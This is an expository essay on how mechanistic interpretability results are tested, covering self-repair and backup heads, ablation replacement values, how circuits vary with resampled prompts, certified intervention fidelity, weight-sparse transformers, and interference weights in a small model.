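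Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements true or false, each paired with another that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the right and wrong answers.

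They then looked for later neurons and directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" or "wrong". To measure one of these at a given dose, they set the core to that dose on both statements, replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right answer disappeared. This contribution followed a straight line:

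$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose "own" is −0.2 and the slope $\gamma$ is −0.5. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the direction contributes −0.7, so it opposes the right answer. It contributes −0.2 when the core is neutral and +0.3 when the core is reversed. A researcher who tested only the intact and reversed states would see a harmful component become helpful after damage and might call it a backup.

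Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They chose the directions for their connection with words about truth, so the ratio may not hold for the rest of the model. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the law covers only the range of values that occurs naturally.

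The weights also partly predicted the slopes. For each direction, the researchers measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the stream. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope. It doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the direction's ordinary contribution in the intact model. The result is still useful to those who favour studying weights, because it lets them roughly predict beforehand how strongly a component will respond to damage.

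### Backups that switch on, or opposition that was always there

If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay flat as the main component weakens, then rise once the weakening passes some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contribution changed linearly, and they report the same for seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit, all of them counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, but their measurements fit fairly well with backups being active all along. The backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more name movers.

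In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, even without ablation, what one layer adds to the residual stream points partly against what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they made the earlier layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, as a compensating layer would. A single linear response can account for both the opposition and this reversal, without a separate mechanism that turns on when the contribution is removed.

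That is good independent evidence for standing opposition, but it doesn't explain the original backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families where the effect is missing.

A fixed compensation slope also doesn't account for the measured interaction by itself. If a later component always subtracted 0.7 of whatever a name mover adds, on clean and corrupted prompts alike, noising and denoising would both measure 30% of the name mover's direct effect, and the interaction would be zero. The measured interaction for the leading name mover was −2.281, so either the slope changes with the rest of the prompt or some later computation is nonlinear, such as attention, normalisation or a cap on the output. Ahmad and colleagues measured slopes only within closely matched pairs, where a fixed slope may be a good approximation.

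Their lines are also averages over hundreds of pairs of statements, so a component that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair could still produce a smooth slope. The standing account seems to explain the true-or-false results better, and it probably applies to part of the indirect object circuit, but components may still switch on abruptly for individual prompts.

### Replacement values and unnatural states

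Some of a model's response to an ablation may be unrelated to how the model normally works. An ablation can combine activations that no prompt would ever produce together, and the model was not trained to handle such states sensibly. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many reported cases of self-repair are side effects of these unnatural combinations.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of harm from ablation. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information in the replacement value. If a head normally signals that a text is in English and a researcher replaces its output with the value for French, later layers lose the correct signal and also receive one that contradicts the prompt.

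To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's original output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The constant $a$ that minimizes the average $\mathcal{L}$ does at least as well as any other replacement that ignores the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average $\mathcal{L}$ can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

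"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compares the harm from optimal ablation with the harm from the usual methods for each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It also ranks the components by each method and compares these rankings with those from patching in activations from a matched prompt with different names.

| Usual method | Harm from optimal ablation, as a share of the usual method's (median) | Usual method's rank correlation with matched patching |
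|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |

Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with matched patching. For a typical component, about nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. This is a serious problem for plain weight ablation, which also uses zero. But the optimal value is a constant, so a researcher can include it in the edit as a bias, as with mean ablation.

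The constant used in optimal ablation can't carry information about a particular input, but it can carry whatever all the test prompts have in common. If a head makes the model name a person, and every test prompt calls for a person's name, the constant can have the same effect and the head will look useless. Later layers can also still compensate, so a small effect may mean that other components made up for the ablated one.

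The value is only one of the choices involved. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list five others:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- which token positions to include
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

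Researchers who compared seven published studies found that no two had made the same choices of method, and that small changes in method could greatly alter a circuit's score. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well.

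Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that other researchers have attributed some of the odd results in circuit testing to how the interventions are built. They cite, among other works, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher weakens a component gradually:

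| Explanation | Small reduction, within the natural range | Normalisation scale frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Standing opposition | Later components respond at once, in proportion | Response remains |
| Backup that switches on | No response until a threshold | Response remains |
| Normalisation | All remaining contributions grow slightly | Response disappears |
| Unnatural state | Little or no response | Response may remain |

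The name movers in GPT-2 small would suit this test because researchers already know which heads respond. They would need many small doses between 1 and 0, and a separate curve for each prompt so that averaging couldn't hide a threshold. They should also record each backup head's output at every dose. If the logit difference stays high while the backups' outputs stay the same, the cause is a cap or another nonlinearity later in the network, and no component has taken over.

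Repeating the test with clean and corrupted versions of the surrounding prompt would show whether the slope is fixed. If the slope is the same in both, the result would support the strongest form of the standing account but leave the large interactions unexplained.

Another test needs no intervention, because the name movers contribute more on some ordinary prompts than on others. If the backup heads contribute more when the name movers contribute less, among prompts that are otherwise closely matched, their response is part of the model's normal computation. If that pattern appears only after an ablation, the ablation results probably describe the damaged model more than the intact one.

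## Whether an explanation holds beyond the prompts tested

Weight interventions don't automatically give more general results than activation interventions. A researcher who patches a head on 500 prompts about landmarks learns what the head does on prompts about landmarks. Zeroing the head's output weights changes the model on every input, but the researcher sees the effect only on the text they run through it. If they run the same 500 prompts, the experiment gives no evidence about Python code or French poetry, although the edit applies to both. A researcher can also zero the head's activation at every position of a million tokens of ordinary text, which is the same experiment as zeroing its output weights and running the model on that text.

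How far a result extends depends more on the text used to test it than on whether the study ablates activations or edits weights. Circuit studies usually use prompts written for a chosen task, while some recent studies of weights start with a sample of training data.

### How much circuits change with the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so a different sample could give a different circuit. The paper studies GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the indirect object task, subject-verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt.

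In one study of GPT-2 small, the effect of each connection between components was measured exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with a form of attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would cut this noise by a factor of ten, but the remaining noise can still change the circuit. Connections are either kept or discarded based on their scores, so a small shift in a borderline score can add or remove one.

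To see how much this matters, they resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and extracted a circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 score 72/128, or 0.56. These are some of the results:

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, newly generated prompts | Overlap, paraphrases | Answers that differ from the full model's (resampled prompts) |
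|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Average over all tasks and models | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 44% |

The last column shows that several of the Llama circuits hardly match the model, so it isn't surprising that they vary. The first row is more worrying because its circuits mostly match the model but still differ from one another.

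New prompts gave more stable circuits than resampling the old ones, which is odd. New prompts bring sampling noise too, so with samples of equal size the two should vary about equally. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the share of differing answers also fell from 66% to 15% with new prompts. The two set-ups probably differed in some other way, so I wouldn't conclude from this comparison that circuits are robust to new wording.

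The choice of method also matters. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task from GPT-2 small while varying the data, the intervention, and how they estimated, averaged and selected scores. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, far fewer than random selection would produce, so the circuits drew on the same small set of connections. They overlapped much less within that set. In the paper's list of the most frequent connections, only four appear in more than 80% of the circuits (the text gives seven).

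Méloux and colleagues suggest a provisional standard of average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of task and model in their resampling table, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. They concede that the overlap index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail even if only its peripheral connections vary. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a guarantee that a circuit's structure won't change under limited changes to the dataset.

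### Deciding when enough interventions have been run

Even with the circuit fixed, its score is an average over the trials that someone happened to run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to define the quantity they are estimating:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; i\sim\Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the logit difference that a patch recovers. If a researcher fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance, the measured average lies within

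$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, that is ±0.043.

Researchers usually watch the results come in and stop when the evidence looks good, and every look is another chance to be misled by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error, $\delta$, among all possible stopping points. The $n$th gets $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so the shares add up to $\delta$. After 1,000 trials the interval is ±0.095, more than twice as wide as when the number of trials is fixed in advance, but it holds whenever the researcher stops.

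Asiaee gets narrower intervals from a betting argument. A hypothetical gambler bets against a proposed value of $\theta$ at odds that would be fair if the value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the researcher can reject any value against which the gambler has done so. When the scores vary little, the researcher can reject wrong values quickly.

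On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 0.972 of the logit difference on average. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 samples and at least 0.95 after 357. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000.

A circuit of just three name mover heads had a recovery score of 0.964, and the betting method certified a score of at least 0.90 after 110 samples. That bound is correct, but late heads like these can score highly by passing on what earlier heads computed, so a high score doesn't show that the three heads explain the behaviour.

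How well an explanation holds depends just as much on the interventions used to test it. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. To compare the reduced network with the original, he replaced the values of some remaining units in both networks with their values on a second image. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best of the reduced networks gave the same answer as the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, the figure was 68.9%. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers who assumed the other replacement rate.

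The method also lets researchers look for failures without biasing the average. If they sample a suspicious intervention three times as often as $\Pi$ would, they count each of its results one-third as much. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one must also divide the allowed error among all the circuits tested.

None of this extends a result to prompts outside $\mathcal{D}$. Even within $\mathcal{D}$, an explanation can average 0.95 and still fail completely on 5% of prompts, which could be all the prompts of one kind. Asiaee presents the method as a way to estimate a chosen quantity reliably, not to find out whether an explanation captures the real causal structure.

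### Models trained to have few weights

A circuit can fail to generalise because its parts do other things on other text. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so nobody can list its possible roles by looking at its connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which this is sometimes possible.

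They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

They then wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single dimensions of the residual stream or of a head) that could do the task when all the others were fixed at their averages over the training data. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

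The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to attend to the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to copy the type of mark to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, which limits what else they could be doing. Other circuits are less isolated. One that counts brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

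The bracket circuit is nevertheless better evidence that an explanation can generalise. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough, as it should be inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this mechanism. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice. A very long list should lower the average and make the model close a nested list only once, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model made both errors, and dense models of similar ability also made the second. An explanation found on one set of prompts correctly predicted behaviour on another, which is much stronger evidence than a high score on the first set.

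Making a model's weights sparse increases computation 100- to 1,000-fold. With the total number of weights fixed, zeroing more of them gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

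They also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon.

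The search for small circuits can find one that works only on prompts like those used in the search. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the search on models trained on simple stories. In one task the prompt names two people, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the model must choose the pronoun that matches the first person's gender. The two people had different genders in every prompt used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model still got 81% of those prompts right. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target score, but many of those found circuits that failed almost completely on same-gender prompts, so they had isolated a rule that the model wasn't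 relying on.

The search could even produce a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. One circuit of about 30 nodes followed male names with "is" and female names with "when" more than 95% of the time. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The fault is in the search, not necessarily in sparse training. A stricter test, such as the adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition, might have rejected these circuits.

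### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim start from ordinary text instead of a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they take one nonzero weight at a time and try to describe when it matters:

1. Run the model on a sample of text, then run it again with that weight set to zero. At every position, measure how far the predictions move, using the KL divergence.
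2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens on either side.
3. Give these to a language model and ask for a short description in words and a Python function that returns true or false at each position. Repeat to get 100 candidates.
4. Run the original model with the weight switched on only where the function returns true, then only where it returns false.

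The last step yields two scores. Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_{\text{true}}$ the loss with it on only where the function is true, and $L_{\text{false}}$ the loss with it on only elsewhere. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{false}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

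Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0040. If the weight is kept on only where its description applies, the loss is 2.0005, so the recovery, or the fraction of the increase that is undone, is 0.875. If it is kept on only elsewhere, the loss is 2.0036, and the same fraction, called the inverse, is 0.10. The description therefore covers nearly all the cases where the weight matters. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the description applies at no more than half of all positions. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "always".

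Like the per-position masks in parameter decomposition, this switching is not a fixed edit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each chosen description on text the language model had not seen. For the strictest measure, they scored each description on ten more samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
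|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strict pass rate about sixfold. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the four models' ranking.

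In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. Among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, about a quarter have one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of a sparse model's parameters can be explained, but this holds only because they count the zeros, which do nothing.

Successful descriptions are usually simple. One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The method can also add detail to what activations suggest. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, seven respond to punctuation, and three lower the neuron's activation at words like "thought" and "believed".

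These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. The functions can test only nearby tokens, so they would probably fail for a weight that responds to a broad meaning. The new text also came from the same source as the old. A weight that matters at "import" in Python code might do something else in an English paragraph about trade, and the study did not test for such shifts.

### Connections that exist because features share space

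A more ambitious approach would be to read a model's weights directly, as one reads a program, to learn what the model would do on untested inputs. This is difficult when a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, because the features' directions must overlap.

Suppose one feature writes $(1, 0)$ to a two-dimensional stream. A second part of the model reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$, because other features already occupy the remaining directions. The connection between them has strength

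$$(0.6,\ 0.8)\cdot(1,\ 0) = 0.6$$

although training never needed one. If the two rarely matter on the same text, training has little reason to remove it. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained at Anthropic. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied the matrices to get the strength of every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

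They measured two things for each one. *Helpfulness* is how much the average loss rises when they remove the virtual weight, so it is negative for a harmful one. It takes a great deal of computation, because most virtual weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. *Effectiveness* is a cheaper estimate of how much the virtual weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a virtual weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$, it is

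$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ the probability of token $j$. A large virtual weight can therefore have almost no effect. With $s = 1$, a weight of 5 into a token with a probability of 0.00001 contributes about 0.0001. A weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.105, over 800 times as much.

In this model, the connection with the largest weight from the token "IN" to any next token favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection makes predictions slightly worse whenever it has any effect. Ranking the connections from "IN" by weight alone would put it first, even though it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones, which favour plausible capital letters such as "T" and "E".

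Large virtual weights can mislead in another way. One feature responds mainly to new lines in code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. A second route through attention supplies nearly the opposite amount at each position, so their sum is nearly constant and neither route makes sense alone. In other cases, size is a good guide. For example, the largest outputs of a feature for Chinese text favour Chinese characters.

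Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective ones were helpful. In a random sample, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that still leaves about 8 million to explain, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units and that better ones would leave fewer connections.

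The study weakens the case that reading weights can produce explanations that don't depend on the prompts tested. The strength of a connection comes from the weights alone, but both tests of whether it matters are averages over training text. A connection that has no effect there could still have one on unusual text, where the competing signals are weaker. Removing only the virtual weight that connects "IN" to "utions" also doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model, because the parameters that produce it also produce many others.

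### From a set of prompts to the model

The first step in testing an activation result is to repeat the whole search on resampled prompts, rather than only scoring the finished circuit on more prompts. Drori's pronoun circuits would have passed any number of additional tests on prompts with one man and one woman. Researchers should also search ordinary text for places where the circuit's components are active but the task is absent. If ablating the components there changes the model's predictions, the circuit describes only one of their roles, and any claim about what they do in the model as a whole must include the others.

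Researchers who edit weights can show that an explanation holds broadly only if they measure the effect on a wide range of text. They must then test their description of the weights on a different kind of text. For a Python model, this might be long English comments or code in another programming language. They also need to change several weights together, because a weight with a reliable description may matter only when another weight has a certain value. If they decompose the model into parts and claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant, they need to check whether any combination of changes to the rest damages the model's output, both on the text used to find the parts and on new text.

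If an explanation holds on all $n$ randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/n$ of such inputs. After 3,000 successes, that bound is one in 1,000. This is useful for a claim about typical text, but it can't rule out a different mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million. To find such a mechanism, researchers need an explanation specific enough to predict where it should fail, like the account of bracket counting.
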